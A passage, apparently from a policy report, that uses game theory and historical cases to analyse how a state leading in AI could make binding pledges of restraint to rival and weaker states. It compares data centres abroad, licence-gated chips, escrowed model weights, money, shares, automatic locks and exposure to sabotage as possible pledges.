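The risk of war depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. If the same 30-point rise took ten years, the rival would lose only three points by waiting another year, and the growing state could compensate it along the way. Powell shows that fighting breaks out when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. A sudden jump in AI capability should therefore be more dangerous than slow growth to the same level.

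In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has to attack before it exists or not at all. They suggest that a rival might risk a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would not escalate.

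### A game about restraint

Patell and Guest model the AI leader's side of this problem. In their game the leader, which they take to be the United States, is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating others and an aggressive one would gain a lot, but only the leader knows which it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a signal of size m, such as a pledge.
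2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If the rival has waited, the leader gets a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

When the signal is a pledge that the leader loses only by exploiting its advantage, the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | AI leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −c | −c |
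| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and a restrained leader exploits its advantage | −m | −V_B |
| The rival waits and an aggressive leader exploits its advantage | V_D − m | −V_B |

Here c is what each side loses in a war, V_B is what the rival loses if the leader dominates it, and V_D is what an aggressive leader gains from dominance. V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight than be dominated. For illustration, let c = 30, V_D = 100, and V_B = 300. The game leaves out a good deal. For example, a preventive war in the game always stops the leader from getting its advantage, but a real one might not.

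### Why spending money up front proves little

A government that mobilises its army in a crisis takes on a burden that a bluffing government might not accept, so it gives its opponent some evidence that it isn't bluffing. Patell and Guest prove that, in their game, an AI leader can't show its restraint in the same way by spending a large sum that it will never get back.

Suppose the rival attacks any leader that doesn't spend 20, and either kind of leader would lose 30 in a war. A restrained leader spends the 20 because that is the smaller loss. An aggressive leader also spends it, because it avoids the same war and later gains 100 from dominance, ending up with 80. A restrained leader would spend up to 30 to avoid war, and an aggressive leader would spend up to 130. The rival therefore can't set a sum that only a restrained leader would spend, because an aggressive leader gains more from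 avoiding war. Spreading the payments over many years makes no difference if the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds the same difficulty with rising states in general. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the US-led international order, but American observers could not tell whether it was content with that order or waiting until it had more power, since cooperation made sense either way. Yoder adds that a well-meaning state may be reluctant to send costly signals. Cutting its army, for example, could leave it vulnerable to a third country. This reluctance makes it easier for a hostile state to pass as friendly.

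### How large the pledge has to be

A pledge works differently because the leader loses it only by breaking the promise. An aggressive leader that already has its advantage gets V_D − m by exploiting it and 0 by holding back. It holds back only if

m ≥ V_D.

This is the basic pledge condition, with dominance as the temptation and forfeiture certain if the leader breaks its promise. A rival that sees a pledge of that size can safely wait, because neither type of leader will exploit its advantage. Both types are willing to give it, since refusing means war and an honest leader loses nothing by pledging. Patell and Guest get the same result for a deposit the leader hands over at the start and recovers by behaving well, except that the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks.

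As in the simpler model, the rival usually learns nothing about the leader's character from such a pledge. The exception arises when an aggressive leader is so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, and the pledge is at least V_D + c (130 in the example). In that case, an aggressive leader refuses to give the pledge and only a restrained leader gives it. The rival then learns the leader's type, but it discovers that a leader is aggressive only when war is about to start.

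V_D in the formula must be the net gain from dominance, which may be smaller than it first appears. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state can be certain of winning and still suffer heavy losses. Subduing China might divert American resources from very rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and leave some risk of a nuclear strike on American cities. For many American governments the net gain could well be negative, in which case no pledge would be needed to secure the promise. But Delaney also finds it hard to imagine the United States saying or doing anything beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage.

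### The power shift and the type shift

The power shift problem is so serious because the pledge has to be worth at least V_D when the leader could exploit its advantage, which may be many years after it signed. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of American annual output. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the same sum would be about a third of one per cent, while the gain from dominance might have grown.

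A government's reputation can lose its value as a pledge in the same way. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Yoder cites experiments in which people either penalised leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not penalise them for breaking assurances at all. Allies might object, but their objections matter only if the leading state still needs them and they are able to leave. Patell and Guest expect that some deterrent would remain, because ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they think it is probably too weak to secure the promise alone.

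For the type shift, let p be the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive, or gives way to one that is, before the advantage arrives. The rival then expects to lose pV_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

In the example, c/V_B is 30/300, or 10 per cent. If each presidential election carried a 5 per cent chance of permanently bringing an aggressive government to power, the cumulative risk would be just under 10 per cent after two elections and about 14 per cent after three.

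This formula applies less widely than it seems to, because a pledge worth at least V_D also restrains an aggressive leader. With such a pledge, it shouldn't matter if a restrained leader becomes aggressive. The shift matters when the pledge is too small to restrain an aggressive leader and the rival is relying on the present government's character, or when a later government values dominance more than anyone allowed for. A pledge therefore has to be large enough to restrain the worst government that might plausibly come to power, even if nobody doubts the current one.

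Powell also points out that a faction may choose to fight if winning a war would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. A pledge of public money could fail for the same reason. Taxpayers would bear most of the loss, while the people deciding whether to break the promise might gain power at home.

### When a fixed pledge stops binding

The power shift can be combined with the danger that the leader takes its pledge back. Suppose the leader gives a pledge worth 100 to it. Exploiting its power would bring it 10 when it signs, and this temptation grows by half each year. At first it could not retake the pledge by force, but its chance of doing so rises by 10 percentage points a year. The expected forfeit is the value of the pledge multiplied by the chance that the leader fails to retake it. (All of these figures are invented.)

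| Years after signing | Temptation | Chance of retaking the pledge | Expected forfeit | Does the pledge bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 15 | 10% | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | 23 | 20% | 80 | Yes |
| 3 | 34 | 30% | 70 | Yes |
| 4 | 51 | 40% | 60 | Yes |
| 5 | 76 | 50% | 50 | No |
| 6 | 114 | 60% | 40 | No |

The pledge stops binding in year five. It would last only one year longer if the leader could never retake it, because by year six the temptation is larger than the whole pledge. Doubling the pledge to 200 also adds one year. A pledge of 1,000 fails in year eight, when the temptation is 256 and the expected forfeit is 200. By year ten the leader is certain to get its pledge back, so a pledge of any size fails.

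In the analysis so far, the pledge has kept its value to the leader. If the leader's growing wealth also made the pledge worth a sixth less to it each year, the original pledge would fail to secure the promise in year four.

Both sides can do this calculation before they sign. The other state should treat the pledge as security for about four years, even if the treaty is worded as permanent. That may still be useful if other countries are likely to catch up by then. But good behaviour during those four years would be weak evidence of how the leader will behave in the fifth, because even an aggressive leader has good reason to behave well until the pledge stops binding.

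### How much reassurance a rival needs

In the analysis so far, the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest reply that real governments would be much less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough.

In the example, the rival waits as long as it puts its risk of being dominated at 10 per cent or less. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will get one if it is, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then exploit it. The total risk is 15 per cent, so the rival attacks. If a pledge and some other measures reduce the chance of exploitation to 30 per cent, the total risk falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival waits, even though it still doesn't trust the leader very much.

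Reassuring the rival is even easier when war would be more destructive. If a nuclear war would be almost as bad for the rival as being dominated, c/V_B is close to one and the rival will tolerate a large risk before it attacks. *War as a Commitment Problem* quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment, but the United States never started one.

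*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a moratorium on superintelligence, also finds that cooperation is more in states' own interest when they are unsure whether superintelligence can be built, and when the winner's advantage would be small.

Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, preventive war would usually be a mistake, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in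 a crisis.

Estimates of the risk that China would attack American AI are mostly guesswork. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, which could include hacking and sabotage as well as missiles. The chance of both is therefore 42 per cent. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is high enough to give an American government some reason to offer China a pledge.

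### When the other state cannot attack

Most forgoing states could not attack an AI leader, which changes the leader's incentives. Yoder argues that a state has reason to reassure another only if the other can make itself safer in ways that leave the first state worse off. Otherwise, the stronger state does better by exaggerating its demands and collecting concessions.

The same thing happens in Patell and Guest's game if we remove the rival's option to attack. An aggressive leader now gets 100 without a pledge and nothing with a binding one, so it gives none. A restrained leader still loses nothing by giving a binding pledge. Such a pledge would then be good evidence of restraint, which it usually isn't in the original game. But a forgoing state most needs a pledge when the leader is aggressive, and an aggressive leader would not offer a binding one.

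A forgoing state's bargaining power comes from its option to refuse rather than from an army. Until it signs, it can keep developing AI itself, work with the leader's competitors, or withhold anything the leader needs from it. A country with a serious AI programme might get a substantial pledge, but only before it dismantles the programme, because its bargaining power shrinks from then on. A country that could never have built frontier AI can ask for much less, but it also gives up much less. Only the extra risk from signing should count against the agreement. If a state values the benefits on offer at 15 and the loss from domination at 300, it should sign as long as doing so raises its chance of being dominated by less than 5 percentage points. For a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, the increase may be close to zero.

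Giving up AI development is also a concession that makes the other side stronger. Powell discusses similar bargains over territory with military value, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He reports Fearon's result that if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. Instead, the growing state keeps raising its demands, always to the point where the other is indifferent between accepting and fighting. This is more worrying for a forgoing state than for a great power, because a forgoing state that falls a little further behind each year could lose its independence without being attacked. A pledge that the leader forfeits only by using force would not protect it.

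People do seem to find promises from strong states less believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans in 2018 to imagine that China was demanding recognition of its claim to some islands that Japan administers. Some read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. When China was stronger, people believed its threats more and its assurances less. They believed the assurances more if they had read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam, which suggests that a record of restraint helps. But regional superiority falls far short of a decisive advantage, and Cebul and colleagues note that knowing a state's character does not by itself solve a commitment problem.

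Cebul and colleagues also describe a real promise to a much weaker state. In 2003 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow, and then gave up his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which they call arguably a breach of those assurances. By then the United States had a different president and a new reason to act, Gaddafi's use of force against a rebellion. Libya held nothing that the United States would lose by intervening.

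A forgoing state that received a pledge might still be unable to guard it. If an AI leader's chance of retaking its pledge was 50% when it signed and rose by 10 percentage points a year, the pledge of 100 in the earlier example would fail in year three instead of year five.

A forgoing state might do better by relying on a stronger country's threat. If the AI leader has to give a pledge to a nuclear-armed rival anyway, forgoing states could ask that the leader also forfeit the pledge if it moves against them. This would work only if the rival cared enough about those states to enforce the terms, and the rival might give up the terms in return for something it wanted more.

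## Proposals for what an AI leader could hand over

Anything an AI leader pledged would have to stay out of the leader's reach and keep its value as the leader grew richer and stronger. Researchers have suggested several candidates, mostly as ways for the United States to reassure China or another nuclear power. Some are detailed engineering proposals, and others take up only a sentence or a footnote. A pledge that would satisfy China might still be useless to a forgoing state, which is weaker than the powers these researchers had in mind.

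Private companies own most of the assets in question. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that companies controlled about 80 per cent of the computing power in their sample, which covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total in early 2025. About 75 per cent of the sample's computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. A government that wanted to pledge a data centre would have to buy it, lease it or order its owner to put it at risk. If it gave such an order without promising compensation, a breach would mostly hurt the company's shareholders, whereas the checklist requires the loss to fall on the people who decide whether to break the promise.

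### Data centres on foreign soil

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is that the United States place a large number of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems in a country over which it has little control, and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. In ordinary escrow, a deposit returned on a fixed date provides no security afterwards, so a leader that plans to cheat can wait until then. This proposal avoids that problem because the United States could use the chips where they are, so the host would never need to return them.

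In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a data centre in a neutral country, jointly controlled by the state making a promise and the states checking it. Nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree, and each may reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines. They suggest that states move compute into such centres gradually and in step. Several host countries would be better than one, because a single host could extract concessions by threatening to switch the machines off. The centres are mainly meant to check compliance with AI rules, but Harack and colleagues point out that a state with compute at risk in a neutral country also has more to lose by leaving an agreement.

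Working chips are valuable to almost anyone, so the host has a reason to seize them even from a leader that keeps its promises. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone breaks in, and that could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. A host that seized such chips would get scrap, while the leader would lose as much as if the host had stolen working machines. Few other pledges are so valuable to the giver and nearly useless to the holder. If the leader broke its promise, the host could also easily impose the penalty by cutting off the power.

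The closest real example is a 5-gigawatt data centre project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though nobody designed it as a pledge. American companies and G42, an Emirati AI firm, are building the project, which is one of the largest outside the United States. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and 200 megawatts of it were due to come online in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. On that basis, a finished Stargate UAE would hold very roughly 5 per cent of the world's total.

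In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran chose these targets because the United States had made data centres in the region serve its military as well as civilian customers, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026).

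The attacks show that a fairly weak state can put a data centre out of action for months, so a host could carry out the forfeit if it wanted to. They also show that a third country can destroy the pledge while the leader is keeping its promise. The leader then suffers an undeserved loss and has no pledge left to forfeit if it later breaks its promise.

The host would also have trouble keeping the pledge safe. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the project over several sites, protect it with air defences and put parts of it underground. A small host might need help defending a pledge like this, most likely from the leader. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Troops stationed in an ally's country may reassure it about other enemies, but the troops at Al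 Dhafra would also be well placed to take the pledge back.

In the Emirati deal, the weaker party also gives something like a pledge. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. The American government could freeze that investment, so the UAE has something at risk.

A leader could also prepare for a breach by building new data centres at home and moving its important work there, as the Samians quietly recovered their hostages before breaking with Athens. The host would still have every chip it started with, but the leader would no longer need them. An agreement would therefore have to fix the share of the leader's compute that stays abroad, so other states would need to know how much it has at home.

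### What losing compute would cost

The loss of a data centre is temporary if the leader can build another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and that one frontier facility took only about four. Suppose a leader kept a quarter of its compute abroad and forfeited that quarter. If replacing it took a year, the leader would lose the equivalent of three months' use of all its compute. If replacing it took four months, the leader would lose the equivalent of one month's use.

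Better algorithms would further reduce the effect of losing compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a leader that lost a quarter of its compute would make up for it with about two months of algorithmic progress, and one that lost half would need less than five months.

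Training one advanced model already takes only a small part of the world's compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is roughly one in 670 of the chips counted worldwide, so a leader could keep most of its compute abroad and still train a frontier model at home.

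Compute still has some value as a pledge. Kaplan also calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and a better model makes every chip more useful. The economic value of a foreign data centre could therefore rise even as the compute needed for any particular dangerous project falls.

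Which effect matters more depends on how the leader would dominate other states. If it needed millions of AI systems working for years, losing half its compute would badly set back its plans. If one very capable system could design a decisive weapon, the leader would need only the chips it had kept at home. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so a forgoing state shouldn't count on compute abroad for more than a few years.

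### Chips that need other states' permission

Other states could have a hold on compute that never leaves the leader's territory. Petrie and colleagues call their technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Used as a pledge, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
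2. The processor lets the AI chip work only while it has a valid licence, a message bearing the cryptographic signatures of the states that hold the keys.
3. The licence runs out after a fixed time, perhaps three months.
4. If the states sign a new licence, the chip keeps working. Otherwise it stops.

The designers prefer an expiring licence to a remote off switch because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. The owner could block an order to stop, but it can't forge the signature on a new licence.

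Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the same series, suggest using such licences to create a mutual veto that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. They don't expect any bloc to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give leverage to states that are behind, so that they can ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

As a pledge, a veto has three advantages over data centres abroad. It can cover nearly all of the leader's compute, the holder can't use the chips itself, and the holder can punish a breach just by leaving a document unsigned. King Stephen, by contrast, would have had to order the hanging of a small boy, and he couldn't bring himself to do it.

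It matters a good deal who holds the keys. Harack and colleagues point out that if the leader ran the licensing system itself, it could leave the agreement and keep all its hardware. The keys therefore have to be with other states, and several can share them. Suppose five states hold one key each. After a real breach, each has a 60 per cent chance of refusing to sign, and if the leader has kept its word, each still has a 5 per cent chance of refusing because of some other quarrel. (The figures are invented, and each state decides independently.)

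| Rule | Chips stop after a breach | Chips stop although the leader was honest |
|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | 99% | 23% |
| Any three signatures are enough | 68% | 0.1% |

Requiring every signature makes it almost certain that a leader who breaks its promise will forfeit the pledge, but an honest leader would also run a large risk at each licence renewal and would probably refuse the deal. The majority rule is much safer for the leader, though it gives a dishonest one a fair chance of finding three allies to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose a compromise for their own version, in which all the main states must approve new rules but a smaller number can extend the old ones, so that one state cannot shut everything down over a disagreement.

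The length of each licence is another compromise. A leader that struck just after a renewal would have up to three months before its chips stopped. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make accidental shutdowns more likely. Aarne and Petrie think it implausible at present that a state could complete a decisive move within hours, but a state could do much more in three months, especially if AI is improving quickly.

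In April 2025 the hardware was far from ready. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they thought strong physical security and sophisticated checking could take several years, and that early versions would have to compromise on both. Existing security features on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over many chips. States would also have to trust the factories, so Aarne and Petrie propose international inspectors, random tests and possibly two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc.

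The leader could try to defeat the enclosures, and better AI might help it do so just as the temptation to cheat grew. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case, in which one state secretly learns how to bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's, so the veto disarms the states it was supposed to protect.

A leader could also use chips that have no enclosure. It might report some missing, keep old ones, or start making unrestricted ones, although new production would take time and give others some warning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous projects need fewer chips, the first part of any such regime to fail is the detection of hidden compute. They say hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The 30,000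 H100s in the earlier calculation would fit into three data centres of about that size. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant sites with little loss.

Licences still seem more promising than data centres abroad, because the leader can't recover a signature by sending in troops. The two could also be combined. If the chips in a foreign data centre needed foreign licences, the leader would have to capture the building and defeat the locks. But a state could demand signatures by threatening the key holders, and small states are easy to threaten. A forgoing state would be safer if some of the keys were held by nuclear-armed countries that cared what happened to it.

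Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer to promise only that it won't use AI to threaten other states' security, while trailing states press for limits on the lead itself. They think the trailing states may do so early, while those states still have military and economic leverage. A state giving up its AI programme would likewise need its key before dismantling the programme.

### Model weights

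Model weights are the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned. An AI leader could deposit a copy of its best model's weights with another state, which would agree to use or publish them only if the leader broke its promise. This idea is an inference from proposals about escrow and chip security, not a published plan for a pledge.

In a forfeit, the leader would keep its own copy of the model but lose the advantage of being the only one to have it. The holder can inflict that loss at any time by secretly copying the weights, and returning the deposit later would not reverse it. The weights would also be extremely useful to the holder. Expropriation is therefore a worse danger with weights than with any other candidate, and a forgoing state that held a frontier model might no longer be giving up very much.

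Encryption would help if the holder kept the encrypted file and several states each held part of the key, so that no single state could open it. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip licences. But if enough of the states agreed to open the file, they could together expropriate an honest leader, and they would have a strong reason to do it.

Weights also lose their value quickly. Finke cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A deposit older than that would contain little that China couldn't already build, although a country without its own developers might value it for longer. Rome replaced most of Antiochus's hostages every three years, but an AI leader would have to replace its deposited weights every few months. The leader would presumably stop replacing them before breaking its promise, which would at least serve as a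 warning.

It is also doubtful that holders would carry out the forfeit. Publishing a very capable model could help terrorists and criminals everywhere, including in the holder's own country. A holder could avoid this by keeping the model private, but a state with few chips couldn't make much use of it against a leader with millions.

### Money, shares and rare objects

Patell and Guest also consider an escrow of money or other assets, and suggest two ways to keep the deposit effective. The escrow could return it only a considerable time after the leader reached a specified level of AI, giving others time to catch up or negotiate. Or the leader could add to the deposit as its economy grew. A forgoing state has promised not to catch up, so it would benefit less from the first method than China would. The second method requires the leader to keep adding to the deposit even as it has less reason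 to.

The leader's own currency or bonds would be a poor pledge. The United States can issue more dollars and refuse to honour its bonds. If an escrow agent destroyed a deposit of American government bonds, the American government would owe less. Gold is better in this respect, but there may not be enough of it. At $4,000 an ounce, the American reserve of about 8,100 tonnes would be worth roughly a trillion dollars, which is small compared with what the leader might gain from dominance.

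A leader with advanced weapons might also use them to take the deposit back. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on any protected state. The leader would then have to attack its victim and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. This works for chips or objects, which someone on site can destroy, but gold is very hard to destroy quickly.

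Shares in AI companies would handle the power shift problem better, because their value could rise with the leader's wealth. (Pledging shares is again an inference.) In the earlier example, the temptation grew by half each year, and a fixed pledge of 100 that the leader could never retake stopped binding in year six. If the leader instead pledged shares worth 100 and their value rose by a quarter each year, the pledge would stop binding in year thirteen.

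The weakness of shares as a pledge is that the country giving them would still control them. Shares are entries in a register, and the law of the country where a company is incorporated determines who counts as a shareholder. A leader that had decided to break its promise could therefore cancel a foreign holder's shares by decree. The Russian money frozen in 2022, by contrast, was in the hands of the governments that froze it. Shares in companies with large operations abroad would be somewhat safer, because foreign courts could seize those operations. Most shares also belong to private investors, so the government would first have to buy some, much as the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

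In a footnote, Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI wouldn't make more abundant. The original Declaration of Independence, for instance, would be precious to Americans, of modest use to a foreign government and easy to burn, so it meets several of the conditions that money fails. But it is too small a pledge, because a president willing to dominate the world would hardly stop for fear of losing a document, however much voters loved it.

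### Locks on the leader's own systems

A leader could arrange for its own systems to fail if it attacked, instead of giving assets to someone else. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Sensors would monitor for evidence of a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. If they detected it, a mechanism would lock or damage important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres.

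With a switch, nobody would have to decide whether to punish the leader, and a holder would have nothing to steal. The snapback of sanctions on Iran was similar in form, but it relied on governments to carry out the penalty, whereas a switch would impose it directly.

The leader would still physically hold the switch and everything connected to it. Its engineers could remove the mechanism shortly before an attack, or build new weapons and AI systems without one. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such unlocked systems could itself trigger the penalty, but they consider this much more speculative. Other states would need permanent access to some of the leader's most secret facilities to be confident that the locks were still there.

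The sensors would also have to distinguish an attack from an accident, a defensive operation or a trick. An enemy might forge evidence of a first strike to disable the leader's defences and then invade. States could add a way to cancel a false alarm, as the Security Council could in principle have stopped snapback, but a dominant state might use the same procedure to escape the penalty. A leader could also dominate a small country by rigging its elections or ruining its economy, which wouldn't set off sensors built to detect an attack.

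Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. These would prevent a breach instead of punishing one, so they aren't pledges. It would be hard to design a weapon that could determine who started a war, but easier to design one that checks its location and doesn't work inside another country's borders. Other states would still have to verify that most of the leader's arsenal had such limits and that the leader was not building replacements without them.

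### Leaving data centres open to sabotage

In another footnote, Patell and Guest observe that a cruder kind of kill switch may already exist, because foreign hackers have got into American infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this sort of vulnerability. They argue that a state which sees a rival about to gain dominance through AI can sabotage the project, escalating from spying and covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

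"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a deterrence strategy and argues that it largely describes the existing situation. MAIM becomes a pledge only if the leader promises to stay vulnerable, for example by not putting its data centres underground or surrounding them with air defences. The idea of such a promise is an inference, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their cities exposed.

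Exposure to sabotage would put nearly all the leader's compute at risk, and nobody would have to guard anything. The rival could also act before the leader gained a decisive advantage, whereas most pledges let the rival punish the leader only after it has used one. In this respect, exposure to sabotage suits the AI problem better than the other candidates.

It is also much more dangerous. The rival alone would judge whether the leader had gone too far, and it might mistake ordinary progress in AI for a bid for dominance. An attack based on such a mistake could start a nuclear war. A leader that left its data centres exposed to one rival would also expose them to everyone else, and the Emirati plans for interceptors and underground sites show how governments react to an attack. Compute would be harder to find and hit if developers needed less of it or spread it over many small sites, and AI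 might also improve the leader's defences.

Most forgoing states couldn't carry out such an attack on the United States or China. The data centres Iran reached were a short distance across the Gulf, much closer than Virginia or Texas. A forgoing state would benefit only if a stronger country sabotaged the leader's AI for its own reasons.

### Access that the leader can withdraw

An AI leader is more likely to offer access to its AI services than any of these pledges. Access may be very valuable to the forgoing state, and could be its main reason to sign. But it gives that state no security for the leader's promise, because the leader could break its word and cut off the service while losing at most a customer.

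The United States showed in 2026 how quickly it could restrict access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). They became available again on 1 July. Because the government forced the withdrawal, a contract with a private supplier would have given foreign customers little protection.

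A second measure reached computing power outside the United States. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need American licences for their advanced AI chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, but it is plausible that losing access would slow Moonshot's releases.

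In both cases the United States could take away something the user valued. A forgoing state that came to depend on American AI for its hospitals and tax offices would in effect be giving the leader a pledge. That might make the state keep its promise not to build frontier AI, but it would not restrain the leader.

Petrie and colleagues describe a way to make access harder to withdraw. A developer could install a model on secure chips held by another state, which could then use the model privately and irrevocably but couldn't copy or change its weights. This would protect a forgoing state from being cut off, at least until the model became outdated, but only if the chips worked without regular permission from the leader. If they needed an American licence every three months, the leader could still withdraw access by refusing to renew it. Even irrevocable access wouldn't be a pledge, because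 the leader would have given up the same thing whether or not it kept its promise.

### The candidates compared

The table covers cases where the AI leader is the giver and the other states have agreed to the arrangement in advance. Uses marked "Inference" go beyond what the published proposals recommend.

| Candidate | Value to the leader | Value to the holder | Who physically controls it | Does it keep its value? | Can the leader retake or evade it? | Who judges a breach | Status |
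|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad | High if it depends on them | High, or low if seized chips destroy themselves | Host state, sometimes jointly | Uncertain; better algorithms and new building reduce the loss | Yes, by force or by moving work home | Host or joint controllers | Published (Patell and Guest; Harack and colleagues) |
| Chips that need foreign licences | Very high | Low, apart from the leverage | Leader has the chips, other states the keys | Fairly well, while most compute needs licences | Yes, with hidden chips, broken locks or threats to key holders | Key holders | Published; hardware immature in April 2025 |
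| Model weights | High for some months | Very high | Holder, ideally with a divided key | No, unless the leader keeps replacing them | It can't recall a copy, but it can stop sending new ones | Key holders | Inference |
| Money or gold | Moderate, falling as the leader grows richer | High | Escrow agent | Poorly, unless the leader adds to it | Yes, by force; it can also cancel its own bonds | Escrow agent | Published for money; gold is an inference |
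| Shares in AI companies | Moderate to high | High | Registrar, usually under the leader's law | Well, if AI companies prosper | Yes, by decree | Escrow agent | Inference |
| Rare historical objects | Sentimental, probably too small | Low | Escrow agent | Well | Yes, by force, unless the holder destroys them first | Escrow agent | Published in a footnote |
| Automatic locks | Very high | None | Leader | Only if new systems have locks too | Yes, by removing them or building unlocked systems | Sensors, perhaps with a power to cancel | Published as speculative |
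| Exposure to sabotage | Very high | None | Leader, within a rival's reach | Until defences improve or compute disperses | Yes, by hardening or hiding sites | The rival alone | Published as deterrence; inference as a pledge |
| Access to AI services (not a pledge) | Low; it loses a customer | High | Leader | While the leader keeps updating it | Yes, at once | Leader | Existing practice |
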